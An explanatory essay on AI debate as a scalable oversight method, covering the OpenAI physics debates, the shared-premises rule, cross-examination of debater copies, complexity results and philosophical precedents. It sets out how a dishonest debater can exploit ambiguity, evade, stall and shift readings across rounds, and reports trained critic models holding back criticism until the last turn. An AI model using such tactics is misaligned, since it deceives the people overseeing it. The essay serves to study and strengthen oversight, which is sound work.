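# AI debate with a weak judge who relies only on premises both debaters accept

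## The 2019 OpenAI physics debates, where agreed claims counted as true

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who oversee them. In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, a team at OpenAI, tried it out with people in every role. The idea came from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training on those verdicts should teach the systems that honesty wins. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the judge treats claims they cannot check. *Writeup*, the team's account of the work (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, February 2020), includes the instruction that if both debaters agree about a claim, the judge can take it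 to be true. A claim that both debaters accept, by saying so or by leaving it unchallenged, is a shared premise. Under the shared-premises rule, a weak judge, meaning one who knows less than the debaters or reasons less well, takes shared premises as given and rules only on the point still in dispute. The team's instruction was one of a larger set of rules, and the team reported no comparison of debates with and without it.

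Barnes and colleagues compared training an AI to hiring a physicist. Paying the physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson rewards lazy and wrong answers. A scheme that still gets correct answers from the physicist might also train an AI that knows more than its overseers. So people who knew physics stood in for the AI systems, and people who knew little physics served as judges. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

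The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought and little mathematics. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader must work out whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. The team wanted puzzles that attentive judges often get wrong, that debaters reliably get right, and that no single argument settles. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos show what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation of why. The team had also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full and the judge saw only in quotation. They chose physics partly because the judge of a physics question lacks the concepts as well as the facts.

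The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time after spending at most 10 minutes on the debate. It had first planned to collect many verdicts from workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines: the judges' guesses before reading anything, and their choices after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed, and better judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour, still did not get reliable results. The team concluded that it should look for an advantage for the honest side that any participant could feel, rather than a slight statistical edge over a baseline.

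Barnes and colleagues do not report reaching the 90 percent or give any accuracy figure. They wrote that their debate rules still had many easily found failures, which is why they tested the rules mostly among themselves. Barnes later told Filan (2021) on the AXRP podcast that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had been doing, which was closer to fiddling around. The work is therefore decent evidence of how arguments go wrong in front of a lay judge, but it shows hardly anything about how often the repaired rules produce the right verdict.

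### Why free debate failed

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing free-form statements of up to 350 characters. The case for debate requires that the honest debater can identify the flaw in the opposing argument and make the outcome depend on it, but in these debates the dishonest debater often evaded this. In an exchange about the iceberg, one debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The other asked what "varying" meant and then posed a question of its own, which Barnes and colleagues interpreted as stalling. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and the debaters drifted into repeating their most persuasive points.

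Control of the framing was a subtler problem. The dishonest debater would break the problem down in the wrong way, then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking the breakdown did worse than one who got to build a case first. This makes it harder to justify having judges rely on shared premises, since an honest opponent would have to accept every one of those claims.

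Filan suggested to Barnes that a judge who read more closely would have coped, but she thought closer reading would not be enough. If two physicists are discussing a problem you do not understand, and each tells you the other's argument has a flaw, you cannot tell which alleged flaw to pursue, however closely you listen. The debaters do know where the mistake lies, so the team designed the debate to use that knowledge.

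### The rules

A debate under the new rules runs in rounds. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The judge eventually decides whether the claim with the objection attached is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. Both debaters write at the same time. Each supports their position with two to four smaller claims, and the whole argument, including the statement it supports, must fit in 250 characters, roughly forty words.

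Then, again simultaneously, each debater objects to the other's argument. The objections can target single claims or how the claims fit together, and there can be any number of them, but they share another 250 characters. Because both debaters present an argument and object to the other's, neither can win just by setting the terms of the debate.

The debater who receives an objection then either concedes it, making it part of their own argument, or challenges it. Challenging an objection means being willing to stake the debate on it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new, narrower round, a step known as recursion, and the others drop out. The depth limit, which is the number of further rounds still allowed, falls by one, and the winner of the new round wins the entire debate.

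The team left open who should pick the objection to pursue, and in tests they let the dishonest debater choose, as the worst case. By the time of the interview with Filan they had a better method, in which a debater could give up a small part of their score to decide where the debate went next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times and earn back all the lost points on reaching it, while a dishonest debater facing an honest opponent has no mistake to reach and keeps losing points.

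The debate stops when every objection has been conceded or when the depth limit reaches zero. The judge then reads the transcript and rules only on the last claim and the last objection, using earlier rounds to understand what the words in the last round mean. The judge never rules on the original physics problem as a whole.

### Nine primes or eight

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the procedure by asking how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The dishonest debater claims there are nine, and the honest debater correctly objects that there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19).

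To support the total of nine primes, the dishonest debater claims that five are in the range up to 10, which leaves four between 10 and 20. The honest debater accepts the count of four between 10 and 20, which is correct, but objects that there are also only four up to 10. The next round therefore covers only the numbers up to 10.

Here the dishonest debater has to defend the answer five, and does so by claiming that there are two primes between 5 and 10. That leaves three primes up to 5, which is again correct (2, 3 and 5). The honest debater objects that there is only one prime between 5 and 10. No objection remains in the last round, and the judge has to decide whether there are one or two primes from 6 to 10, where the only prime is 7.

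The word "between" is ambiguous in this example. If the interval between 5 and 10 includes 5, it contains two primes, 5 and 7, and the dishonest debater's claim is true. But then 5 is counted in both parts, so they no longer add up to the number of primes up to 10. A debater who never fixes the meaning could defend either the count or the sum, whichever was challenged. The honest debater prevents this through cross-examination, by questioning a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later debate. Here the copy answers that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10.

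The judge has checked five of the twenty numbers and found a false step in the argument that there are nine primes. To conclude that there are eight, the judge must also accept that there are three primes up to 5 and four between 10 and 20. A judge who cannot count that far has no reason to accept those counts except that neither debater disputed them. Barnes made the same point to Filan about debates in general, saying that a transcript should not convince anybody by itself because it supports the winner's answer only if you assume that the unchallenged answers were correct.

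### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues told judges to suppose that at least one of the two debaters was perfectly honest and never lied or misled. Under that assumption, any claim both debaters agree on is true, because the honest one agrees with it. A debater should also lose if the judge finds compelling evidence that they lied, because the other debater must then be the honest one. The team thought that catching a debater in a lie would be much easier for the judge than weighing the total strength of two arguments.

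Both debaters can accept a false claim even when one of them is honest. The honest debater may not know the subject well enough to recognize the error, or may let the claim pass because all objections in a round must fit in 250 characters. Neither problem matters in the primes example, but both might in a physics debate, where each claim depends on a chain of concepts.

In real training, the assumption that agreed claims are true will often be false. Early on, both debaters may lie freely, and two copies of one model can agree on something untrue. Barnes and colleagues accepted this but argued that debaters still have an incentive to be honest, provided that every dishonest strategy loses more than half the time against an honest opponent. In a game where two players have the same options and one wins, two honest players each win half the time. A player who switches to lying against an honest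 opponent wins less than half the time, so neither gains by switching. Lying also can't be the best policy overall, because a best policy in such a game must win at least half the time against every opponent, including an honest one. The argument doesn't depend on who wins debates between two liars, so honest play is still optimal even if the judge gets all of those debates wrong.

This argument is sound if its condition holds, but the physics debates had not yet shown that it does. The argument also concerns where the best strategies lie, and a learning system still has to find them. Barnes and colleagues raised this problem themselves. If the judge reliably prefers complete honesty to dishonesty but does not reliably prefer a small lie to a big one, then training does not push two lying systems toward honesty, and it may never find the honest strategy. A commenter on their post thought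 training might still push them that way, since the more blatant liar will tend to get caught first. The commenter added that this depends on how strict judges are about irrelevant points, because a debater caught in a lie will argue that the lie did not matter.

The team was less comfortable with its instructions on concessions. When a debate ends early because nobody has challenged anything, the judge is told to assume that each conceded objection would more likely than not have held up in another round, and that the remaining claims have no obvious objections. Barnes and colleagues said they were "pretty sure" this was wrong. A debater with a 10 percent chance of winning has reason to raise any objection with a better than 10 percent chance of succeeding. The honest debater should challenge an objection only if doing so gives better odds of winning than conceding it.

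In an invented example, an honest debater expects to win 85 percent of the time after conceding a point, and 80 percent of the time after challenging it and moving the whole debate there, so it concedes. The judge will then suppose that the objection was probably valid, although they would have rejected it in four out of five cases if it had been debated. This undermines the practice of treating accepted claims as true, because the honest debater did not believe the objection and conceded only to make better use of the remaining rounds. There is no easy correction, because how much a judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, and debaters decide that by guessing what the judge will infer.

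### What an unchallenged claim is worth

In July 2020, Abram Demski asked what instructions a judge should follow (*How should AI debate be judged?*, abramdemski 2020). His example was a long list of numbers and a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. One debater says the total is 92. The other says it is 91, with the first half adding up to 50 and the second to 41. If the first debater disputes one of the halves, the two can split that half again, and so on down to a pair that the judge can add.

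A judge who believes only what they can verify cannot settle a debate over the sum of a long list. With 1,024 numbers, it takes nine halvings to get down to a pair, and at each halving the judge leaves the undisputed half unchecked. The judge verifies only the sum of that final pair and has to rely on the debaters' claims for the rest of the list. So they have to give unchallenged claims some credit, or debate cannot get them further than they could have got alone. Demski considered the simplest way of doing so, a rule he knew from high-school debating, under which a statement is right if nobody opposes it and wrong if somebody refutes it, unless the refutation is itself refuted. He called this a terrible rule and dropped it without much analysis because it rewards whoever gets the last word. For example, the last speaker can claim that the first half adds up to 51 when nobody is left to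 object.

Christiano replied in Demski's thread the next day. If n rounds remain and nobody challenges anything, he wrote, the judge should give their best answer assuming that each debater could have defended each of their statements in a debate with n − 1 rounds. When no rounds remain, the judge gives their best guess after reading what the debaters wrote.

So an opponent's silence is stronger evidence for a claim when more rounds of debate could have followed it. Suppose a debater makes a claim about the sum of eight numbers from the earlier list. With two rounds left, an opponent who thinks the claim is false can narrow the dispute to four numbers and then to two, which the judge can add. If the opponent doesn't challenge the claim, that is some evidence that it is true. With one round left, the opponent could only narrow the dispute to four numbers, which the judge cannot add, so silence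 is much weaker evidence, and on the last turn it is no evidence at all.

So Christiano's judge does not reward having the last word, which seems to me to answer the objection as Demski first put it. Demski then pressed it in another form. If debaters know the length of the debate, they can make indefensible statements at the very end. One step earlier they can make statements that no one could refute in a single step, and so on back to the beginning. Christiano replied that a judge who hears "X because Y and Z" with no depth left should accept X only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are obvious to the judge. Otherwise the judge stays unsure about X and everything that rests on it. A bad claim at the end then gains nothing, so a claim one level up has to hold against an opponent who can reduce it to things the judge finds obvious. Repeating this reasoning level by level, starting from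 what the judge can see alone, supports the debate where Demski's version undermined it.

Christiano called it "basically the open research question" how much a judge may infer from knowing that two rival answers would both survive a debate of a given length. He also granted that the assumption does not hold at the start of training. Even at the end, he wrote, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to win by a wide margin if they challenge. Those expectations match the truth of the claim when false claims lose, but not when an argument is too large for either debater to find the faulty step. In practice, the team had been giving judges the rougher instruction to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. A debater whose arguments were simple enough to settle within the available depth would then usually beat one whose claims could as reasonably have gone the other way.

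Demski had suggested ending debates at random, so that no one knows which turn is last. He later worked out for himself why this still rewards lying, in his December 2020 post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Suppose a convincing rebuttal earns one point, a debater whose rebuttal is then refuted loses one, and the debate ends after any given turn with probability p. A dishonest rebuttal earns its point at once and loses it only if the debate continues, so it gains p points on average. To remove this gain, he set the loss at two points.

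In the same post, Demski dropped the assumption that unchallenged claims are true. He found it strange to ask a person to accept claims about enormous computations until someone disproves them. His alternative judge weighs each statement on its merits and assumes only that no one will defeat it later. This greatly limits the questions debate can settle. In the theory of Irving, Christiano and Amodei, debate between ideal players can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Demski's version reaches only NP, the problems whose answers are quick to check once somebody supplies them. The difference is roughly what the judge gains by trusting unchallenged claims.

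In the comments, Demski and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah worked out a fairly precise condition for when the last word matters. If every argument, honest or not, has some reply that will convince the judge, then whoever speaks last wins, and no scoring rule can tell honest play from dishonest. If the dishonest replies run out before the rounds do, the honest debater always gets the last word, and honesty is the only stable strategy. Shah took the second case as the usual hope for debate. Demski, who like Shah had no data on the question, suspected that a clever enough opponent can find a reply to anything. He hoped instead that such replies would be harder to find against honest arguments than against dishonest ones.

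Demski also found a way for a dishonest debater to keep the dispute from ever reaching a claim that would settle it. One debater argues that 2 + 2 is 4 and breaks this into steps. The other says it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less than that. When asked which step of the honest argument is wrong, the second debater says they do not know, and asks which of their own assumptions is wrong. If the debate turns to those assumptions, they can support 2 + 3 = 6 with another false sum, and so on until the rounds run out. Shah thought the OpenAI rules prevented this by making each side attack the other's argument. Demski pointed out that they do not, because a debater may challenge the honest side's objections, and if the debate recurses on one of those, it stays inside the dishonest argument from then on. Shah's fix was to explore both arguments in parallel, which takes twice as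 much work.

Letting one debater speak last has since caused trouble with trained models as well. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, discusses a project at the research programme MATS in which critic models learned to hold back their most valuable criticism until the final turn. The post recommends a rule from American policy debate, a school and university contest in which the last four speeches may not introduce new arguments and judges ignore any that appear. In the comments, Ethan Elasky, who works on debate for AI safety, proposed using the payments that Barnes had described for a different purpose. A debater who hears something egregiously wrong at the end could give up a little reward to get another round and answer it. If a debater who has that option leaves the final claim unanswered, the judge has some reason to treat the claim as agreed.

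## Cross-examination as a way to pin down what the opponent accepts

In the primes example, the dishonest debater could have used the ambiguity of "between" to avoid losing if nobody had fixed its meaning. Barnes and colleagues repeatedly ran into this problem in their physics debates, where a phrase that looked plain could have several reasonable readings and the outcome depended on which one applied. Two debaters may accept the same sentence but mean different things by it, in which case they haven't agreed on a premise the judge can rely on.

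A dishonest debater can exploit ambiguity. They argue for a conclusion Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y, where X has two readings. One reading is true but does not imply Y, and the other implies Y but is false. If the honest debater disputes X, the opponent claims to have meant the true reading. If the honest debater disputes the step from X to Y, the opponent claims to have meant the reading that implies Y. Barnes and colleagues compared this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which somebody makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

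The rule about shared premises makes it easier for a debater to exploit ambiguous wording. Each new round follows a single objection, so the honest debater can dispute a premise or the step from it to the conclusion, and whichever they leave alone counts as agreed. Recursion adds to the problem because it separates a small claim from the context that showed what its words meant. The judge cannot just rule against whoever speaks ambiguously, because an honest debater with 250 characters to explain an unfamiliar concept will be ambiguous too.

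The team's main example is an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. An object's displacement is the volume of water it pushes aside, and a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. Suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms and the air next to nothing. The iceberg then displaces 90 litres, of which the ice might account for 75 and the bubble for 15. Once water has replaced the air, the ice sinks until 90 litres of it lie below the waterline.

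The displacement of the ice alone has gone up from 75 litres to 90, but the ice and its air together displaced 90 litres all along, so the water level has not moved. "Its displacement increases" is true if "it" means the ice, but "so the water spills over" follows only if "it" means the ice and the air. An honest debater can try to explain this switch in meaning to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably in the space available. They expected it to work even less well on harder subjects, since volume and displacement are fairly easy ideas for a lay judge.

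### Questioning an earlier copy

Their remedy, which grew out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, lets a debater question the opponent as the opponent was at an earlier point. The debater asks about something the opponent has written (a claim, an objection or an earlier answer) in at most 200 characters. Under the rules, a copy of the opponent from just after they wrote that text replies, also in at most 200 characters. The debater can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. That question and answer replace the debater's argument for the round.

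In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described saving a copy of the debater whenever they make a statement. When questioned, that copy does not know which branch of the debate the later rounds followed, so it cannot choose the reading of the statement that suits the current round.

In the iceberg example, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the underwater volume of the ice and air together or of the ice only. If the copy mostly answers that it means the ice only, the honest debater accepts that the displacement increases and attacks the conclusion, because more ice under water does not mean that the iceberg pushes aside more water in total. If the opponent later says they meant the ice and the air, the honest debater quotes the copy's answer.

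If the copy mostly answers that it means both, the honest debater attacks the earlier claim instead. The air escapes rather than sinking lower in the water with the ice, and the total displacement stays at 90 litres.

The copy may also refuse to answer, or reply that neither reading is right. Barnes and colleagues hoped, but did not show, that the honest debater could deal with this by rephrasing the question to address the copy's complaints and, if the refusals continued, quoting one to show the judge that the opponent was being evasive.

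If a copy sometimes gives one reading and sometimes the other, the honest debater can usually find two conflicting answers and show both to the judge. For example, an answer that comes up one time in five will appear at least once in ten attempts about 89 percent of the time. The opponent therefore has to either commit to one reading, which makes one step of the argument false, or contradict themselves in front of the judge.

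Before the main argument begins, each debater can use the same procedure to ask the other which claims on a list it accepts. The judge may then take the claims that both accept as true. This is a better source of shared premises than concessions made during the debate, which may be tactical. A copy questioned at the start does not know how the opponent will use its answer, so it has less to gain from slanting it.

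This questioning happens outside the main thread, so the judge doesn't have to read it unless a debater quotes from it. In the primes debate, the honest debater used the answer about "between" to decide where to attack, and the judge never needed to see it. A quoted exchange can take up to 400 characters, compared with 250 for an ordinary argument.

Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but they did not report a comparison of debates with and without it. Cross-examination does not change the rule that the judge relies only on premises both debaters accept, but it affects how likely the debaters are to have agreed on the same thing.

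*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, describes the problem that cross-examination addresses as "path-dependent lying". A dishonest debater can call a proposition true along one path through the possible arguments and false along another, a freedom the honest debater lacks. The remedy is to erase the opponent's memory of the current debate, ask it whether the proposition is true, and bring the answer back into the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, pointed out that this doesn't require a second model, because the same model can answer with the earlier messages removed from its context. They also used separate copies to draw random numbers that neither debater controls.

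### From PSPACE to NEXP

Without cross-examination, debate between ideal players can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, which are those a computer with little memory can answer given enough time. Irving and colleagues' examples include counting an exponentially large collection of objects that are each easy to check, and working out whether the first player wins at Go. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE because its transcripts are short. A computer can find out who would win by trying every possible sequence of statements in turn, and it only has to remember the current one.

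Barnes and colleagues used a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape in simple steps, to show how ambiguity creates this limit. Their machine runs for 2ⁿ steps, and its state at any moment is too long for the judge to read. The dishonest debater claims that it starts in state A, is in state B halfway through, and ends in state C, which is the wrong final state.

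If the states were short, the honest debater could win by repeatedly halving the computation, as with the long list of numbers. At least one half must contain an error, so the debater would challenge a faulty half each round, and after about n rounds the judge would have only one step to check.

With long states, the judge sees only a vague description of B. The honest debater can handle this in the first round. The machine really reaches one state from A by the halfway point, one state there would lead to C, and the two differ in at least one bit. The honest debater asks the opponent for the value of that bit in B and attacks whichever half the answer makes false. By the next round, the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Exponentially many readings of the middle may fit some reading of the beginning, and exponentially many may fit some reading of the end, with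 none that fits both. No manageable number of questions will then show which half is wrong.

In cross-examination, the honest debater questions a copy of the dishonest debater as it was at the start of the game, so the copy's answers depend only on the question. The honest debater can ask for any bit of any state of the computation. Suppose that, for each bit, the copy gives one value more than half the time. These values form a complete record of the computation, to which the dishonest debater has in effect committed. Since the final state is wrong, at least one state in the record does not follow from the one before it. The honest debater steers the debate to such a step by repeatedly halving the range of steps in dispute.

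Only a few bits matter at the last step, and the judge can read them. If the dishonest debater states the values the copy favours, the judge sees a step that breaks the machine's rules. If they state something else, the honest debater asks the copy until it gives the favoured value, then quotes the contradiction. Even if the copy favours that value only 51 percent of the time, ten attempts will produce it more than 99.9 percent of the time. In their sketch, Barnes and colleagues spelled out only the case where the copy favours one value. A bit has two values, so the only other case is an exact tie, and a copy that splits evenly will soon contradict itself.

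This machine has only one correct record, but NEXP, the larger class of questions that cross-examination brings within reach of debate, also covers problems that require finding a solution, which may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For example, can a map with 2ⁿ regions, whose borders follow from a short rule, be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match? A colouring would be too long to write out, but a debater who says one exists can answer questions about single regions, each put to a fresh copy of the debater. If the copies answer from one fixed colouring and it has a fault, the opponent finds two neighbours of the same colour and shows them to the judge. If they don't answer from a fixed colouring, the opponent keeps asking about one region until the answers differ. Trying all possible transcripts in turn no longer predicts who wins, because the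 copies' answers must be consistent even across transcripts that never both take place.

For this, the honest debater must know how the opponent's copy would answer any of exponentially many questions, and must find the one bad step among them. Barnes and colleagues justified the first requirement by making the two debaters copies of one system, on the grounds that each would then know everything the other knows. But two copies given different puzzles will each study their own, and may know very little about the other's. Running both roles on one network, so that they share its internal computation, would narrow the gap in what they know.

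By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano thought they had been too optimistic about the second part. The results for PSPACE and NEXP both assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. If the honest debater's power is limited, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that this debater has the resources to verify. Barnes and Christiano had encountered false arguments so large that neither debater could find the faulty step. Cross-examination does not help with such arguments, because the opponent can answer every question consistently and the honest debater still does not know which answer is wrong.

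The term "cross-examination" has since acquired a second meaning. In the proofs in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out a whole computation, and the other either accepts it or points to one step as wrong. The judge reads the location of that step and the few values involved, a total of 23 bits for a circuit of about a million logic gates. As in the earlier kind of cross-examination, a debater commits to every value before knowing which one the opponent will dispute, but does it in writing, so the computation must be short enough to write out. The debater doesn't have to be copied, and each value is a bit, so it can't be ambiguous.

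### When an honest debater contradicts itself

Cross-examination works only if the judge can treat a contradiction as a sign of dishonesty, and experiments on language models give some reason for caution about this. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) added an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before test questions. For example, they put a remark about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. For each question they collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how much the answers changed.

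Answers that changed less when the context changed were more often correct. Averaged over 16 models, a correct answer to an arithmetic word problem scored as more stable than a wrong one in about 92 percent of comparisons. On a set of high-school statistics questions the figure was only 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. So models change their answers with the context even when they have no opponent and nothing to gain. Wu and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not whether the models were honest. But on hard questions an honest debater's answers may well waver, and a judge who has been told that contradictions expose liars will rule against that debater.

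A dishonest debater who can choose among ten answers from an honest opponent is more likely to find a stray one to show the judge. If the honest debater gives a stray answer 5 percent of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one about 40 percent of the time. Showing all ten answers would correct the impression, but the judge would have to read them. Better models may reduce the problem, since Wu and colleagues found that newer ones were more stable on the statistics questions.

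Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might be unstable. A debater who wants to keep two readings open gains by giving answers that the opponent cannot predict, but these answers must also match those of the debater's own copies. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which teammates lose if they make different moves and cannot secretly agree on a move. The other team can predict any move that a player can predict from a teammate. The researchers thought that this game had no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies from which neither side would want to depart. Two honest debaters would still be in equilibrium if honesty won as often as the researchers hoped, so the instability would matter mainly while neither debater is honest yet.

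### Evasion, and people who cannot be copied

Barnes and colleagues thought that a dishonest strategy that breaks cross-examination might well exist, and that it would probably involve a mix of evasion and inconsistency. The debater avoids saying anything definite enough to be wrong or to clearly conflict with their other statements. Asked whether a claim C is true, for example, they reply that the question is badly framed. The team answered that a debater has to make specific claims to make their case. A debater who would not commit to C should not be able to use it later, because the opponent can quote the refusal.

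That works if the judge can recognise C when it is reworded, but a judge who does not understand the subject may not. Honest debaters also sometimes have to refuse questions, which can look to the judge just like stalling. In the iceberg debates, "weight" could mean the downward force on the iceberg or its mass times gravity, and these differ slightly because air holds the iceberg up a little. A careful physicist may reasonably refuse to answer a question about weight until somebody says which one is meant.

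The physics debates had human debaters, who can't be copied and questioned as they were earlier in the debate, so the team proposed two substitutes. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer takes the debate back to the round the question was about. The opponent confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there. Once a debate runs to the end without going back, each side could predict every answer it wanted to use, which has the same effect as the opponent committing to those answers. This depends on good faith, since a debater who expects to lose could keep going back indefinitely.

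The second substitute, which the researchers had not tested, uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate and write private notes about what they mean. If a debater suspects that the opponent has changed an answer to suit a later round, the opponent's partner returns, reads the debate and notes up to the point in question, and answers the same question. The suspicious debater's partner then sees both answers, and their team wins the debate if the partner correctly guesses which came from the person who had been outside.

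Commenters on the post found that teams could abuse this test. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team whose chance of winning has dropped below 50 percent gains by demanding the test, even if the answer hasn't changed. One commenter suggested removing the guess by using only yes-or-no questions and giving the win to the challenger if the two answers differ. But a challenger could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest partners would answer it differently.

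## Refuting an opponent from its own beliefs, from Socrates to simulated debates

A debater can sometimes refute an opponent using only the opponent's own claims, because those claims contradict each other. Plato's *Apology* gives an example from the trial of Socrates in Athens in 399 BC. Meletus, one of the accusers, had charged Socrates with corrupting the young and with rejecting the city's gods in favour of new spiritual beings. Socrates questions him in front of the jury at 24d to 27e.

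Socrates asks Meletus whether the charge is that he believes in the wrong gods or in none, and Meletus answers that he believes in none. But Meletus has also sworn that Socrates believes in spiritual things and teaches others about them. After some prodding, Meletus agrees that nobody believes in spiritual things without believing in spirits, just as nobody believes in flute-playing but not in flute-players. He also agrees that spirits are either gods or the children of gods. Anyone who believes in spirits therefore believes in gods, so Meletus has accused Socrates both of believing in gods and of not believing in them.

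Socrates answers the charge of corrupting the young in the same way. Meletus accepts that bad people harm those around them and that nobody wants to be harmed, yet he insists that Socrates corrupts his companions on purpose. Socrates replies that he would then be deliberately turning his companions into people who will harm him. He concludes that either he doesn't corrupt them or he does so unintentionally, in which case he needs instruction rather than a trial.

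This is internal refutation, which shows that claims the opponent accepts contradict the opponent's own thesis. It suits a weak judge, since the jurors don't need to know anything about spirits to see that Meletus can't consistently hold all of these claims. Unlike the cross-examination of model copies, it also works on a person who remembers everything said so far and knows where the questions are heading. The jury still convicted Socrates, who said afterwards that thirty more votes would have acquitted him.

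### What a contradiction proves

John Cooper's entry *Socrates (469–399 BC)* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes the elenchus, the method Socrates uses throughout Plato's early dialogues. Someone states a thesis that they claim to know. Socrates asks for clarifications and for their opinions on related matters, then argues that the thesis is inconsistent with one of those answers. He concludes that they did not have the knowledge they claimed, since a person who had it would not contradict themselves.

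Often he goes further and concludes that the thesis is false. Cooper points out that this doesn't follow, because a contradiction shows that at least one of a person's claims is false but not which one. Euthyphro, a religious expert, defines the pious as whatever pleases all the gods, then accepts other ideas that conflict with this. Socrates treats the definition as refuted and asks for a new one, without considering that one of the other ideas might be wrong. Meletus could likewise have saved his charge by denying that spirits have anything to do with gods.

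Gregory Vlastos, a historian of Greek philosophy, made this objection famous in the 1980s as the problem of the elenchus. He suggested that Socrates made the strong assumption that anyone with a false moral belief also holds true beliefs that contradict it. Without such an assumption, a questioner can show that a person is confused but can't say what the person should believe instead.

The rule about shared premises is one way to fill the gap. Suppose Meletus accepts two claims that conflict with his thesis, and Socrates accepts them too. If at least one of the men is honest and knows the subject, the two claims are true and the thesis must be false. If Meletus alone accepts them, the judge learns only that Meletus is unreliable. A judge told to assume that one debater is honest could still rule for Socrates, but would have learned nothing about spirits. The ruling would rest on a guess about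 the character of Meletus, who might be sincere but muddled.

Socrates came close to adopting the rule himself. In the *Crito*, he tests his friend's proposal that he escape from prison against principles they both accept, and rejects it as inconsistent with them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had no elaborate theory to justify this. He was content to treat what he and the other person agreed on as firm ground until somebody challenged it, and he said more than once that anyone was free to do so. Plato later found this unsatisfactory and wanted beliefs to have some justification beyond seeming plausible to the people in the conversation. An AI debate is open to the same complaint, though the debaters are supposed to know much more than the judge and to have a reason to challenge anything false.

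### Keeping a record of what each side accepts

Aristotle classed arguments of this sort as dialectical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation*, a logical argument starts from true premises and aims to prove its conclusion, whereas a dialectical argument starts from acceptable premises and aims to convince an opponent. In the twentieth century, logicians turned dialectical argument into games with exact rules, which had to specify when a player counts as having accepted a claim.

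Paul Lorenzen, a German logician, devised a game in the late 1950s between a proponent, who defends a thesis, and an opponent, who attacks it. The opponent may assert any basic claim, meaning one without logical words such as "and" or "if", but the proponent may assert one only after the opponent has. With the thesis "if it is raining and cold, then it is raining", the opponent attacks by asserting that it is raining and cold, and asks the proponent to show that it is raining. The proponent asks the opponent to assert the first half of that claim separately, so the opponent has to say that it is raining. The proponent then repeats it, and the opponent has no move left. With the thesis "if it is raining, then it is cold", the opponent never has to say that it is cold, so the proponent can't say it, and loses.

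A thesis is logically true if the proponent can win however the opponent plays. Nobody has to check the facts, because the opponent has already made every basic claim the proponent uses. But the game only shows what follows from the opponent's claims, which can all be false. A judge who wants to know a fact, such as whether it is raining, needs some reason to think that the players' claims are true.

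Charles Hamblin, an Australian philosopher, proposed in 1970 that each participant in a dialogue should have a commitment store, a public list of the statements they can be held to. Participants can commit themselves to statements they privately doubt. In one of Hamblin's systems, a statement enters the speaker's store, and also the listener's unless the listener objects in the next move. An unchallenged statement therefore becomes a shared premise, as it does in the OpenAI debates.

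Jim Mackenzie built on this in a system called DC, whose rules include a move for internal refutation. When the other side's commitments conflict, a player can demand a resolution, and the other side must then withdraw one of the statements or accept what follows from them. The player who makes the demand doesn't choose which statement is withdrawn. So the rules allow for Vlastos's point, since Meletus could have withdrawn his claim about the children of gods.

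de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, gave a language model a set of rules descended from Mackenzie's. A player can assert a claim, ask about it, challenge it, withdraw a commitment to it or demand that the other side resolve it. In early tests the model challenged too much, sometimes questioning every statement a person made, point by point, and the rules on conceding were too thin to stop it. The researchers limited the number of questions and spelled out when to concede. A debater who can challenge for free has little reason to concede anything, and then a judge has no shared premises to work from. In the OpenAI rules, challenging an objection means staking the debate on it, which gives debaters a reason to let sound points stand.

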